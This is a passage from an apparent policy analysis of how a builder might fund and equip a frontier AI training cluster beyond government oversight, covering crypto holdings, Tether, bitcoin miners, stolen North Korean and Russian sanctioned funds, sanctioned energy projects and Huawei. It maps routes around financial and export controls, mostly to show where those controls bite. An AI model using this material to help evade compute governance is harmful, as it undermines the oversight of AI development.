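HavenCo's failure suggests that renting out an ungoverned cluster is risky. It is less relevant to an owner who only wants to train a model, because that owner has no customer payments for a bank to refuse.

### A bank from a patron

A rich patron state could remove the host's fear of being left without a bank by supplying one. Dinny McMahon, an analyst of Chinese markets, told Dziedzic that Bank of China's interest in Nauru reflected a political decision that filling the gap was worth the cost. Bank of China has correspondent relationships with Australian banks, so Nauru could have kept using Australian dollars. Part of Nauru's banking would then have stayed within Australia's reach unless customers moved to yuan.

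The patron would want influence in return, as Australia did. It might ask for a say over the cables, ports and electricity a cluster depends on, and it could then shut the cluster down. A patron that regulated AI training could use this control to supervise the cluster's owner, though one that wanted the models for itself might leave the owner alone.

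## Cryptocurrency wealth and mining companies as a source of money

An owner whose fortune is in cryptocurrency doesn't need a bank to hold it. Bitcoin, the largest cryptocurrency, consists of entries in a public ledger kept by thousands of computers, and whoever has the secret key to an entry can transfer it without permission. A cluster could get this kind of money from four sources. The table compares an example of each with the $50 billion reference cluster.

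| Source | Example | Amount | Share of $50 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large private holdings | Strategy's bitcoin, at the price on 20 November 2026 | $52.5 billion | 105% |
| Stablecoin issuers | Tether's reserves beyond what it owes | $8 billion | 16% |
| Mining companies | IREN's cash in January 2026 | $2.8 billion | 6% |
| Stolen funds | The Binance theft of October 2026, less the part frozen on the first day | $3.3 billion | 7% |

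### What a large holding would fetch

Strategy is an American company that sells shares and debt to buy bitcoin. It holds 848,517 coins, according to BTC-ECHO's *Fast 130 Milliarden USD*. At the 20 November price of about $61,900, they were worth about $52.5 billion. They would have been worth $73.5 billion at the September high of $86,597, so the fall in price removed $21 billion, or two-fifths of the cost of a cluster. Bitcoin's unknown inventor may have more, about 1.1 million coins by common estimates, but those coins have not moved since bitcoin's early years.

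These values come from multiplying the number of coins by the latest price, which may reflect a trade of only a few thousand dollars. A holder selling billions of dollars' worth would need many more buyers, some of whom would pay only a lower price. Financiarul's *Bitcoin a pierdut câștigurile de la sfârșitul verii* (2026) reports that the trading firm Talos measured market depth, the value of orders waiting near the current price. Talos found about $97 million of orders within 1% of the bitcoin price on the ordinary markets of Binance, Kraken and Coinbase. On 9 November the figure fell to $72 million. If Talos counts both buy and sell orders, only about half of that would be available to a seller.

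A holder who sold $5 billion of bitcoin at once would need about 52 times the value of those orders, so the holder would spread the sale over many days as new buyers appeared. Exchanges report tens of billions of dollars of bitcoin trading a day, but some inflate their figures, so this estimate assumes $10 billion of genuine trading. A seller who kept to 5% of that could sell $500 million a day.

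Traders often estimate the effect of a large sale on the price with a square-root rule:

price fall ≈ σ × √(Q / V)

Here σ is the size of an ordinary day's price movement, Q is the amount sold and V is the daily volume. With σ at 2.5% and V at $10 billion, both assumptions, the results are:

| Amount sought | Coins at $62,000 | Multiple of the $97 million depth | Days at $500 million a day | Price fall under the rule |
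|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | 81,000 | 52 | 10 | 1.8% |
| $30 billion, the chips and servers | 484,000 | 309 | 60 | 4.3% |
| $50 billion, the whole cluster | 806,000 | 515 | 100 | 5.6% |

The $5 billion estimate is believable. In July 2025 the brokerage Galaxy Digital sold more than 80,000 bitcoin, then worth over $9 billion, for one early investor, and the price dipped by a few percent before recovering.

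The larger estimates are probably much too low, because the rule comes from smaller orders whose sellers nobody could identify. Anyone can watch a famous holder's coins move on the public ledger, and other owners may rush to sell first. Borrowed money makes such a rush worse. 21shares' *Bitcoin sell-off* (2026) describes how exchanges closed $1.6 billion of bets on a rising bitcoin price between 12 and 14 November because the traders' collateral no longer covered their loans. The rule predicts a 1% fall for a sale of that size, but bitcoin fell 13.5% between 11 and 14 November. 21shares sells cryptocurrency funds and has an interest in how investors read the episode, but the gap is too wide for the forced sales alone to account for it if the rule holds.

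Selling all of Strategy's coins at an average of 30% below their market value would raise about $37 billion. That would pay for the chips and servers but not the whole cluster. Strategy also has debts and preferred shareholders to pay. By 20 November its stock market value was 97% of the value of its bitcoin, according to Sofokleous10's *Bitcoin κάτω από τα 62.000 δολάρια* (2026). Its chairman, Michael Saylor, thinks the company could raise as much as $30 billion more for bitcoin, but that money would come from investors in regulated securities markets.

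A builder who holds bitcoin could borrow against it instead of selling it. A $30 billion loan against $60 billion of coins would start at 50% of their value. A fall like the one from September's high to 20 November would raise the loan to 70% of their value, and many lenders would by then be demanding more collateral or preparing to sell the coins. The builder could lose the coins before the cluster finished a training run.

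Some crypto fortunes consist mainly of shares in private companies, such as Changpeng Zhao's stake in Binance, the largest exchange. Such shares are harder to sell quickly than bitcoin, but the companies can have a lot of ready money. After thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance in October 2026, the exchange set aside more than $6.34 billion of its own funds within two days to cover the loss, according to Prothom Alo's *FBI says North Korea behind USD 6b crypto theft from Binance* (2026). That sum would buy a fifth of the reference cluster's hardware.

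### Tether's profits and reserves

A stablecoin is a token that its issuer promises to redeem at a fixed value, usually one dollar. Tether, based in El Salvador, issues the largest, USDT. It invests the dollars customers pay for new tokens and keeps the interest. Asianet Newsable's *Tether's Safety Cushion Nearly Doubles To $8B In A Single Quarter* gives a net operating profit of $1.5 billion for the third quarter of 2026 and $4.5 billion for the first nine months. Tether (2025) reported a net profit of more than $10 billion for the first nine months of 2025.

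Tether's operating profit excludes changes in the value of its gold and bitcoin, which can be larger than the profit. In the second quarter of 2026, Tether reported $1.5 billion of operating profit but lost about $4.2 billion overall, according to Ledger Insights' *Tether still has a $4 billion buffer* (2026). Ledger Insights traced roughly $4 billion of the non-operating losses to gold, bitcoin and related shares, but could not account for about $1.5 billion.

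Tether's headline total of $191.5 billion in reserves is therefore a poor guide to what it could spend on chips:

| Tether's money | Amount | Could it pay for a cluster? |
|---|---|---|
| Reserves that match its liabilities | $183.5 billion | Only by risking its ability to redeem tokens |
| Excess reserves, end of September 2026 | $8 billion | For about a sixth of one, leaving no cushion against losses |
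| Operating profit, at the 2026 pace | $6 billion a year | In a little over eight years |
| The group's own equity, October 2025 | Nearly $30 billion | Only as far as Tether could sell the investments |

The equity figure is Tether's own, as reported in Cryptonews' *Tether Reports $10B+ YTD Profit And $6.8B Excess Reserves* (2025). It is old and may partly overlap with the excess reserves. Much of the equity is in businesses that Tether couldn't sell quickly.

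Tether could also lend from its main reserves, which already include $14.2 billion of secured loans. That is nearly half the price of the reference cluster's hardware. But a loan for chips ties up money for years, while customers can redeem USDT at any time. The total supply of stablecoins fell by $10.7 billion in the 18 days after the Binance theft.

Tether has already invested in AI hardware on a smaller scale. In 2023 Forbes reported that Tether had spent $420 million on 10,000 H100 chips through an Irish company, as part of an investment in Northern Data, a German data center operator. CryptoPotato's *Tether Announces Strategic Investment Into European AI Firm* reports that Tether confirmed the investment and the Irish company's role but disputed Forbes's figure for the size of the stake. Tether has also put $775 million into the video platform Rumble, according to Fortune. Miller (2026)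 reports in *Rumble Strengthens Position with Northern Data AG Acquisition* that Rumble bought Northern Data in June 2026, and with it about 22,000 Nvidia chips. Tether had agreed to a GPU purchase deal with Rumble that would take effect if the takeover closed.

Those 22,000 chips are about 7% of the number in the reference cluster, and many are several generations older. They are in Europe and the United States, and Rumble is listed on an American stock exchange. Tether's own AI research, under the name QVAC, is aimed at models that run on people's own devices rather than on a frontier cluster.

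### Washington's hold on Tether

Tether's direct and indirect holdings of US Treasury bills come to $132.4 billion, or 69% of its reserves. The New York firm Cantor Fitzgerald has long had custody of most of its Treasury securities. If the US Treasury put Tether on its sanctions list, Cantor would have to freeze them, and Tether would have at most $59 billion left to meet $183.5 billion of liabilities. That threat would probably make Tether give way in any dispute over an ungoverned cluster. Tether could remove much of this leverage by moving its reserves out of the United States, but few other investments are as safe and as easy to sell in such amounts.

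Tether can in turn stop its own customers from moving their USDT, because the token's software lets the company block any address. Tether, its competitor Circle and other firms helped to freeze, within a day, close to $3 billion of the money stolen from Binance, according to Help Net Security's *FBI pins $6.3 billion Binance crypto heist on North Korea* (2026). A builder who kept the cluster's budget in USDT would depend on Tether not to block it, whereas a bank customer can at least spread the money over several banks.

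The GENIUS Act, which President Trump signed in July 2025, writes parts of this arrangement into American law. A licensed issuer must back each token with cash, short-term Treasury bills or similarly safe assets. It must also follow anti-money-laundering rules and be able to freeze tokens under a lawful order. The main provisions take effect by January 2027. From July 2028, American trading platforms may offer a foreign issuer's stablecoin only if the issuer can obey such orders and meets other conditions, including supervision that the Treasury considers comparable.

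A licensed issuer could not put its reserves into chips. USDT's current reserves would not qualify under the Act, since they include gold, bitcoin and loans. Tether launched a separate token for the American market in January 2026 through a federally chartered bank. But the Act lets an issuer's owners spend their profits freely. Tether says it pays for its other investments from profits and excess capital and keeps those investments separate from USDT's reserves, according to CryptoPotato's *Tether Records $1B Net Profit in Q1 Attestation Report* (2026). The main legal limits on a Tether cluster would therefore be those that apply to any rich buyer.

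### Mining companies and their landlords' income

Bitcoin miners use specialised computers to compete to add entries to the ledger, which earns them new coins. The network issues about 450 coins a day. At $61,900 a coin, that is about $10 billion a year for all the world's miners combined, before they pay for electricity. This income could not finance a frontier cluster, even if one company received all of it.

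Miners have sites with the large power connections that new data centers wait for. IREN, which began in Australia and has its main sites in North America, has secured more than 4.5 gigawatts, according to ServerNews' *Iren привлекла $3,6 млрд на закупку ИИ-ускорителей для нужд Microsoft* (2026). That is enough for three reference clusters, including cooling and other overheads, but part of it is at a site in Oklahoma that won't begin connecting to the grid until 2028. Mining computers can't train AI models, and the sheds that hold them usually lack the cooling and networks that AI chips need, so the company still has to build most of a data center.

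IREN used outside money to cover most of the equipment cost for its contract with Microsoft. Microsoft agreed to pay $9.7 billion over five years to use chips at a Texas site with 200 megawatts of computing equipment, and IREN ordered $5.8 billion of chips and other equipment from Dell, according to MEXC News' *IREN, Cipher Mining (CIFR) Stocks Soar On AI Deal News*. IREN then raised $3.6 billion for the chips. Together with $1.9 billion that Microsoft was paying in advance, this covered about 95% of the cost, and IREN had to find the remaining $300 million or so. IREN's revenue for the last quarter of 2025 was $184.7 million, according to ServerNews.

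Cipher takes on less of the cost than IREN does. Amazon will pay Cipher $5.5 billion over 15 years for 300 megawatts of space and power, or about $1.2 million a year per megawatt, and must supply the chips, the most expensive part of the cluster, itself. Microsoft pays IREN about $9.7 million a year per megawatt because IREN also supplies the chips.

TeraWulf and Core Scientific rely on larger companies in the same way. In 2025 TeraWulf leased space in New York State to the cloud startup Fluidstack, and Google guaranteed about $3.2 billion of Fluidstack's obligations in return for a stake in TeraWulf. TeraWulf then sold $3.2 billion of secured bonds at 7.75%. Core Scientific, which came out of bankruptcy in January 2024, converted its sites for CoreWeave under 12-year contracts, and CoreWeave agreed to pay for much of the work.

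This is ordinary debt and customer money, secured by the same kind of anchor contract that other data centers use. An ungoverned cluster would lose access to it for the same reasons. A builder who already had the money could still save years of waiting by using a privately owned miner with a power plant in a lenient country. After China banned mining in 2021, many miners shipped their machines to Kazakhstan, the United States and elsewhere within months.

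Lending by stablecoin holders comes closer to a new source of money. USD.AI, an online lending system that raises money from people who deposit stablecoins, has offered the American company QumulusAI up to $500 million to buy chips. The loans are non-recourse, meaning the lenders can claim the collateral but not the borrower's other assets. QumulusAI (2026) described a first phase of 760 Nvidia chips and a deposit on another 384. Paying for the reference cluster's hardware would take sixty $500 million facilities, and the depositors, like a bank, would want a borrower with customers.

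### Stolen and sanctioned money

North Korea is the largest known thief of cryptocurrency. In February 2025 hackers took $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit, and the FBI blamed a North Korean group it calls TraderTraitor. By early October the analytics firm Elliptic had linked more than $2 billion of that year's thefts to North Korea. The FBI blamed the same group for the Binance theft a year later, although President Trump told reporters, "We don't know if it's North Korea."

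Enforcement has improved since the Bybit theft. Two months afterwards, Bybit's chief executive said less than 4% of the money was frozen, whereas in the Binance case nearly half was frozen within a day. According to 21shares, by mid-November 2026 the Binance thief had not spent 18,270 bitcoin, worth about $1.1 billion, or 522,409 ether, the second-largest cryptocurrency.

If North Korea carried out both years' thefts and kept everything except what was frozen at Binance on the first day, it would have at most about $5.3 billion. That is 18% of the price of the reference cluster's hardware, and the country already needs the money for its weapons programmes. It would also have to buy the hardware from smugglers, whose entire trade with China in 2024 was probably too small to fill one reference cluster.

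Bitcoin has no issuer that can freeze it, but governments can seize it if they obtain the keys. In October 2025 the US Justice Department announced it had taken custody of 127,271 bitcoin, then worth about $15 billion, in a case against the head of a Cambodian business group whom it accuses of running forced-labour scam compounds. A criminal fortune can therefore approach the cost of a frontier cluster, but its owner can lose all of it in a single seizure.

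The payments company A7 and the state-owned bank PSB launched Russia's A7A5, a stablecoin tied to the rouble, for trade payments in January 2025 through an issuer in Kyrgyzstan. UNN's *Russian stablecoin A7A5 transaction volume exceeds $100 billion* (2026) reports that its transactions passed $100 billion within a year, but that daily volume had dropped from a peak of $1.5 billion to $500 million after an EU ban took effect in November 2025.

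Trading in the token then nearly collapsed. 24 Kanal's *Санкційна петля затягнулася* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Elliptic put average daily volume 96% below its peak of a year earlier. Money.bg's *Крипто криза* (2026) attributes the fall to sanctions and to a theft that crippled Grinex, the only exchange where A7A5 traded in large volumes. On 23 July the EU also banned dealings with 14 more crypto platforms. Two weeks after Elliptic's report, the head of PSB claimed that A7A5 had handled nearly $140 billion. The two claims can both be right, although Staunstrup (2026), in *Rysslands hemliga betalsystem omsätter mer än Swish, trots sanktionerna*, thinks they can't. At $500 million a day, the total would have grown from $100 billion to $140 billion in 80 days, and the volume could have collapsed afterwards.

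Neither total measures the money available for a cluster, because the same token is counted again each time it changes hands. In late 2025, all the A7A5 in circulation was worth only about $500 million. A7, the company behind the token, is still operating after the token's fall. Three senior Russian officials joined its board in October 2026 as its role in trade with China grew, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Ministers Join Board of Key Trade Payments Firm A7* (2026).

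### Sellers who want ordinary money

A builder with enough cryptocurrency still has to pay companies that keep their accounts and pay their own suppliers in ordinary money. Bitcoin's price moves too much to suit large invoices. On 15 November 2026 it ranged from $62,018 to $66,055, so the bitcoin for a $1 billion payment could have changed in value by about $65 million within the day. A seller would ask the buyer to convert it first, and any company able to convert billions, such as Galaxy or a large exchange, is regulated and checks its customers.

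A server maker could accept stablecoins directly, and the GENIUS Act may make large companies more comfortable doing so. But the seller would still need its export licence, and its own bank would ask about the $1 billion when it redeemed the tokens. If the issuer froze the tokens after the servers shipped, the seller would lose both the servers and the money. A company with plenty of other customers has little reason to take that risk.

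Paying for all the hardware in USDT would also take $30 billion of tokens, about 16% of those in circulation. Tether and anyone else watching the public ledger would notice a payment that large.

Cryptocurrency is better suited to the smaller bills. Tether claims more than 700 million users, mostly in poorer countries, so staff and local contractors at a remote site might well accept pay in USDT. A state power company might accept it too if its government approved, though it would need ordinary money for imported fuel. Manufacturers of turbines, transformers and cooling equipment for power plants and data centers have the same reasons as a server maker to ask for a bank transfer.

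A Chinese chip maker might worry less about the US Treasury than an American one does, but it too would have to ask for payment in ordinary currency, because China has banned cryptocurrency transactions since 2021.

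## Large projects built under sanctions

Sanctions drove away some of the lenders, contractors, insurers or partners of four large energy projects that Russian companies were planning or building. A cluster's builder might face similar refusals. The projects' costs range from about $11 billion to $36 billion, less than the $50 billion reference cluster but close enough to compare.

A sanctioned project can run short of money, customers, permission to operate, or specialist equipment that only a few firms can supply, such as large gas turbines and pipe-laying ships. It may need permission from the country where the product arrives as well as from the host country. A shortage of any one of these four things can delay a project even if it has plenty of the others.

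| | Yamal LNG | Arctic LNG 2 | Nord Stream 2 | Akkuyu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Arctic gas plant | Arctic gas plant | Gas pipeline from Russia to Germany | Nuclear power plant in Turkey |
| Budget | $27 billion in 2016; later estimate $36 billion | $21 billion to $25 billion | €9.5 billion (about $11 billion) | $20 billion, since exceeded |
| Sanctions | 2014: US limits on loans to the main owner | 2023: US asset freezes on the project and companies linked to it | December 2019: US threat of asset freezes and visa bans for pipelaying firms | From 2022: US sanctions on Russia's central bank and some suppliers |
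| Who withdrew | Western lenders | Foreign partners, a US turbine maker | Swiss-based pipelayer, ship insurers | US banks, after one blocked transfer |
| Who replaced them | Chinese and Russian state lenders | Chinese suppliers and buyers | Russian ships | Russian lenders |
| Delay | 21 months for the loans, little for the plant | 20 months from first gas to first sale | About 20 months | About two years, from several causes |
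| Extra cost | Not published | Discounts of 30% to 40% on the gas | Not published | Not published |
| Late 2026 | Running, but about to lose its EU market | About a quarter of planned output | Complete, never used | First reactor in testing |
| Main bottleneck | Money | Customers, then ships | Permission to operate | Money, in part |

### Yamal LNG

Liquefied natural gas (LNG) is natural gas cooled to a liquid so that tankers can carry it. Novatek, Russia's largest LNG producer, committed to building the Yamal LNG plant in late 2013, according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Western sanctions on icebreakers stall Russia’s Arctic LNG expansion*. In 2014 the United States cut Novatek off from long-term American loans over the war in Ukraine. The sanction did not restrict the plant's suppliers, so French and Japanese contractors kept building it and a South Korean shipyard built its icebreaking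 tankers.

The Yamal LNG plant needed $18 billion to $19 billion in outside financing, and talks with European and Chinese lenders took months (Anchorage Daily News, 2016). In April 2016 two Chinese state banks agreed to lend about $12 billion over 15 years, roughly two-thirds of the total. A Russian state fund provided 150 billion roubles ($2.3 billion), and the Russian banks Sberbank and Gazprombank lent the rest, €3.6 billion. A Russian development bank also guaranteed $3 billion of the debt (Rowlands, *Yamal LNG receives first €450 million tranche from Chinese banks*). The plan at the time was to start production in 2017, and the plant produced its first LNG that December.

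The Chinese loans were not especially expensive. Offshore Energy's *Yamal LNG Secures Funding from Chinese Banks* gives the rate on the euro portion as 3.3 percentage points above the interbank rate during construction and 3.55 points afterwards. The interbank rate was slightly below zero that spring, so Yamal paid little more than 3%, before any fees. If Western banks had charged a full point less, Yamal would have saved only $120 million a year on $12 billion of loans. AidData, a research group that tracks Chinese lending, puts the plant's total cost at about $36 billion, well above the $27 billion budget reported in 2016. However, the two figures may count different things, and the gap may not be due to sanctions.

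Money was still the main constraint on the Yamal LNG project. Gas Processing News' *Russia's Yamal LNG gets $880 M from Chinese loans* (2016) describes the project's future as in jeopardy before the Chinese banks lent. The banks were also protecting a Chinese investment, since the state oil company CNPC owned 20% of the plant and the state-backed Silk Road Fund had agreed in 2015 to buy another 9.9%. An AI cluster's builder seeking similar loans would probably have to offer China something as valuable as a share of the gas.

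Yamal could find it harder to sell its LNG from January 2027, when the EU bans Russian LNG bought under long-term contracts. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in November 2026 that Europe had taken about 80% of the plant's shipments that year. The independent analyst Alexander Sobko told Kommersant that Yamal's 14 icebreaking tankers can't carry its whole output to China by the Arctic route. He thinks they could move about 60% of production during the five-month season if transfers to other ships are well organised. He expects much of the rest to reach buyers by longer, more expensive routes.

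### Arctic LNG 2

The United States acted directly against Novatek's next plant, Arctic LNG 2, sanctioning companies linked to it in September 2023 and its operator on 2 November, according to Euromaidan Press (2024). Anyone who then lent to the plant, supplied it or bought from it risked secondary sanctions. By December, all the foreign partners, which together owned 40% of the project, had declared force majeure, a claim that outside events had released them from their obligations. They included CNPC, which had stayed in Yamal LNG, according to a Russian press report relayed in AOG Digital's *Foreign Shareholders Suspend Participation in Russia's Arctic LNG 2 Project*. China's support for one sanctioned project therefore did not guarantee its support for the next.

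Novatek still had enough money to start production that December, but it couldn't sell the gas. Nearly a year later the plant stopped, even though Novatek had offered discounts of up to 40% (Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s major gas project Arctic LNG-2 stalls under sanctions* (2024)). According to Baird Maritime, the first delivery to a buyer was on 28 August 2025, after Novatek had cut its prices for Chinese customers.

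The American response to these sales was mild. In September 2025 the State Department told S&P Global that buyers faced "significant sanctions risk" and that the United States could also sanction foreign banks that handled the payments. But Washington had just reached a truce in its trade war with Beijing, and an industry source told Baird Maritime that enforcement could hurt American hopes of selling LNG to China. By 19 November the plant had shipped 14 cargoes to the terminal at Beihai (Gas Processing News' *Russia's Arctic LNG 2 ships 14th cargo in 2025 despite Western sanctions* (2025)). Using a single terminal probably protected other Chinese importers from American penalties. In June 2026, according to The Moscow Times, China was preparing a second terminal.

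With buyers available, the shortage of suitable tankers became the main limit. Ships need icebreaking hulls to reach the plant from November to June, and sanctions kept Novatek from getting the icebreaking tankers a South Korean yard had built for it (Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia's largest LNG producer begins gas deliveries to China* (2025)). Staalesen's *Expanding Russian tanker fleet exports more Arctic LNG to China* (2026) counts at least 18 tankers serving the project by August 2026, but Berliner Zeitung's *Von EU-Sanktionsliste gestrichen* reports that only three were of the strongest icebreaking class.

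Novatek acquired two more ice-class tankers in October. The EU had blacklisted both ships but delisted them after receiving guarantees that they would not carry gas from Yamal or Arctic LNG 2, according to MarineLink's *Novatek Acquires Two Ice-Class LNG Carriers*. Those guarantees may still hold, but a company controlled by Novatek now operates the ships. A chip seller who relies on a customer's promise about how the chips will be used runs a similar risk if the chips change hands.

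Missing equipment also limited the plant. According to Kommersant, the American company Baker Hughes shipped only four of about 20 gas turbines before leaving the project after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Novatek redesigned the second of its three production lines to run on electricity from Chinese-built power modules. Two of the four modules arrived in late 2024. The United States sanctioned the Chinese yard holding the other two in January 2025, and they stayed there for more than a year. *China Sends Key Arctic LNG 2 Modules to Russia* (Humpert, 2026) uses satellite images and ship tracking to show that they left for Russia in September 2026. Until those two modules are working, the second line can run at only about half its capacity.

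Berliner Zeitung reports that the consultancy Rystad Energy expected Arctic LNG 2 to produce about 5 million tonnes in 2026, which is 38% of the capacity of the two installed lines and 25% of what Novatek planned for all three. By July, work on the third line had barely resumed, and at least seven of its modules were still in China (Humpert 2026, *Arctic LNG 2 Train 3 Modules Offloaded at Novatek Yard*). *China keeps Arctic LNG 2 alive while Rosneft bets big* (Digges 2026) describes the project as workable but limited, and almost entirely dependent on China.

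That dependence is expensive. Berliner Zeitung's *Trotz US-Sanktionen* puts Novatek's discounts at 30% to 40% below Asian benchmark prices. In November 2026, Novatek's chief executive quoted a European price of $28 to $29 per million British thermal units. If Asian prices were similar, a 35% discount would cost Novatek about $500 million per million tonnes. TotalEnergies (formerly Total) gave up waiting in August and transferred its 10% stake to a Novatek subsidiary, according to *TotalEnergies exits Arctic LNG 2 with 10% stake sale to NordLine* (Debbarma, 2026).

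### Nord Stream 2

The pipeline's owner, Gazprom, arranged financing with European energy companies in 2017, so it already had the money when sanctions came. It planned to finish the pipeline by the end of 2019. Russia, Finland, Sweden and Germany had all issued construction permits by August 2018, but Denmark didn't issue one until October 2019. S&P Global argues that if Denmark had issued its permit earlier, the American sanctions would have come too late to matter.

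The law that President Trump signed on 20 December 2019 covered only companies providing ships and technology to lay the pipe. Work stopped at once because the Swiss-based contractor Allseas withdrew its main vessel (Jamestown Foundation's *They’re Gonna Need A Bigger Boat* (2020)). In September 2020 the world's largest group of shipping insurers announced that it would not cover vessels involved in the project, according to Euronews (2021).

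About 150 kilometres of pipe remained to be laid in Danish waters, roughly 6% of the total length of the two parallel pipes. The Russian ship Fortuna resumed work in December 2020. The United States sanctioned its owner a month later (S&P Global (2021)), but the owner was Russian and the ship kept working. It laid pipe more slowly than the Allseas vessel until a second Russian ship, the Akademik Cherskiy, joined it (S&P Global (2021)). The pipeline was 99% complete by July 2021 (MarineLink (2021)), and Gazprom announced its completion in September.

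The owners never published the cost of the delay. At a return of 5% a year, leaving €9.5 billion idle for 20 months would have cost them about €800 million.

Germany then withheld permission to operate. Its regulator suspended certification in November 2021, and the chancellor halted the process on 22 February 2022, two days before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Explosions that September wrecked one of the two pipes and both pipes of the older Nord Stream 1. Clean Energy Wire records later talk of reviving the project, but no customer has ever received gas through it, so Gazprom gained nothing by replacing the contractor and the insurers.

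### Akkuyu

Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, is building four reactors on Turkey's Mediterranean coast and will own and operate them. Turkey guaranteed to buy much of the electricity at a fixed price, so the plant had a customer before construction began in 2018. Western governments have sanctioned some of Rosatom's subsidiaries but not the company as a whole, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Russian sanctions delay nuclear plant in Turkey*.

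In the summer of 2022, Gazprombank sent a Turkish state bank about $3 billion for the project through Citigroup and a little over $2 billion through JPMorgan. American officials then had JPMorgan block the next $2 billion, according to the Wall Street Journal investigation carried by To Vima. The Justice Department suspected that Russia's central bank was secretly funding the $9 billion loan behind these transfers, and that the plant served as cover for moving money into Turkey (The Kyiv Independent). If so, the builders may have lost less than the $2 billion that was blocked.

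The freeze hurt the project, but construction never stopped. bne IntelliNews' *Critical delay hits Russia’s building of Turkey’s first nuclear plant* attributes a later delay to $7 billion that did not arrive, and reports that nobody had found a way to release the blocked money. Turkey's energy minister also complained in 2024 that the German company Siemens Energy had withheld electrical switchgear, and Rosatom ordered Chinese replacements. Russia has since provided another $9 billion for 2026 and 2027, according to Calea Europeană's *Prima centrală nucleară a Turciei, construită de Rusia, se apropie de operaționalizare*, which counts 23,000 workers at the site. Rosatom is also looking for investors to buy up to 49% of the project.

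In mid-November 2026 Rosatom's head hoped to load fuel into Akkuyu 1 in December and deliver electricity in January or February 2027, according to World Nuclear News' *Akkuyu 1 fuel loading 'could start next month'* (2026). Rosatom was still waiting for the Turkish regulator's permission to run the final tests without fuel, according to Hür Haber's *Türkiye'nin 70 yıllık hayali gerçeğe dönüşüyor!* (2026). The original agreement aimed for the first reactor within seven years of its permits, or about 2025. Sanctions account for only part of the delay and extra cost, since the minister attributes the overrun to the pandemic and higher material and construction costs.

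### Projects that nobody built

These four cases may make sanctions look weaker than they are, because the owners had committed to every project before the main sanctions arrived. Someone who has spent billions on a half-built plant will pay a great deal to finish it. An investor who expects sanctions from the start can drop the project at almost no cost, and will seldom announce the reason. If ten companies planned such projects and sanctions led six to give up before construction, someone who surveyed only the construction sites could find that all four projects were finished, even though sanctions had stopped most of the original ten.

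Foreign companies abandoned two planned LNG plants in Iran at an early stage. Total planned one of them, Pars LNG, with a capacity of about 10 million tonnes a year. In 2008 its chief executive told the Financial Times that investing in Iran carried too much political risk, and Total went no further. Shell and the Spanish company Repsol had dropped an even larger plant, Persian LNG, by 2010. Iran's state LNG project began construction but was still unfinished in 2025. By then Qatar, which draws on the same gas field, had built plants able to export 77 million tonnes a year.

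Other causes besides sanctions were a sharp rise in construction costs, the poor terms Iran offered foreign companies, and Iran's need for much of its gas at home. Still, the threat of sanctions seems to have worked better on Total in Iran, before it had built anything, than on Gazprom in the Baltic, with 94% of the pipe laid. A government that wanted to stop an ungoverned cluster would do best to threaten sanctions before the builder placed its first large order.

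### Applying the four bottlenecks to a cluster

A cluster avoids two of the problems that hurt these projects most. Arctic LNG 2 earned nothing until someone bought its gas and a tanker collected it, whereas a cluster can train its owner's model without customers and send it over a cable. Nord Stream 2 needed Germany's consent because the gas arrived there, but a cluster's owner needs another country's permission only to sell the model's services where that country regulates them. An owner who rented out computing would be in a position more like Novatek's and might have to offer similar discounts.

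A builder backed by China, Russia or another large state could also replace lost finance, as Novatek did at Yamal. The $18.4 billion finance package for that plant would cover about three-fifths of the reference cluster's chips and servers. A private builder without such a backer would have no one to replace the lost finance.

Equipment is the harder problem. Novatek could replace American turbines with Chinese ones, although this meant a redesign and years of reduced output. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all frontier AI chips outside China, whichever company designs them, and three firms make almost all of their specialised memory. Russia already had ships that could finish the pipeline slowly, but it has no factory that could make even an inferior substitute for a frontier chip in large numbers. Chips are, however, easier to conceal than power modules, which satellites can track across an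 ocean.

Delay also does more harm to a cluster than to a gas plant, which can still run for decades if it opens 20 months late. Chips left idle that long would lose two-fifths of their useful life, assuming they last four years.

### Huawei

Huawei is the closest case in computing, because it designs AI chips, builds clusters from them and trains its own models. The United States put the company on the Entity List in May 2019. In 2020 it extended its export controls to foreign-made chips that depend on American technology, and TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September. Huawei's revenue fell by 29% in 2021, mostly because its phone business collapsed. In August 2023, about three years after TSMC stopped supplying it, Huawei released a phone with an advanced processor made by the Chinese manufacturer SMIC.

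These measures restricted Huawei's supplies but not its bank payments, although American investors may not buy its securities. The Wall Street Journal estimated in 2019 that Huawei had benefited from as much as $75 billion in Chinese state support, including about $46 billion in loans and credit lines and $25 billion in tax savings. Huawei disputed the figure and said its research grants were small. Much of the credit went to customers buying its equipment. By 2024 Huawei's revenue had nearly recovered to its 2020 level, and it spent 180 billion yuan (about $25 billion) on research and development that year, half the price of the reference cluster.

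Huawei was nonetheless short of chips. In June 2025 a senior Commerce Department official told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Other estimates were higher, partly because Huawei had a stock of parts that TSMC had made for another customer before discovering in 2024 that they had gone to Huawei. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2026.

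The 910C's advertised speed is about 8 × 10^14 operations a second. If a training run sustains 40% of that, as Meta roughly did with its H100s, the planned output for 2026 would deliver

600,000 × 3.2 × 10^14 ≈ 1.9 × 10^20 operations a second,

or a little under two-thirds of the reference cluster, even with the cautious speed assumed for Rubin chips. The official's figure of 200,000 would give about a fifth. A plan is only a target, and Huawei's output depends on memory chips whose sale to China the United States restricted in December 2024. One model that Huawei described in 2025 trained on about 6,000 of its chips, so its published training runs were then far smaller than the reference cluster.

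Money and a large home market kept Huawei in business, but it still could not quickly get the chipmaking machines it lacked. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced ones, and it has never had permission to sell them to China. Someone building an AI cluster outside regulation would start without Huawei's engineers, customers or strong government backing.

Such a builder might try to buy Huawei's chips instead. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that using Ascend chips could break American export rules, because Huawei probably made them with American technology and without the required licences. A bank that knowingly financed the purchase could then be liable under General Prohibition 10. Chinese state banks might take that risk, as Chinese buyers did with Arctic LNG 2. But the Chinese government would have little reason to let them finance a foreign cluster while Chinese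 companies were short of the same chips.

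## Gulf sovereign funds and Washington's leverage over them

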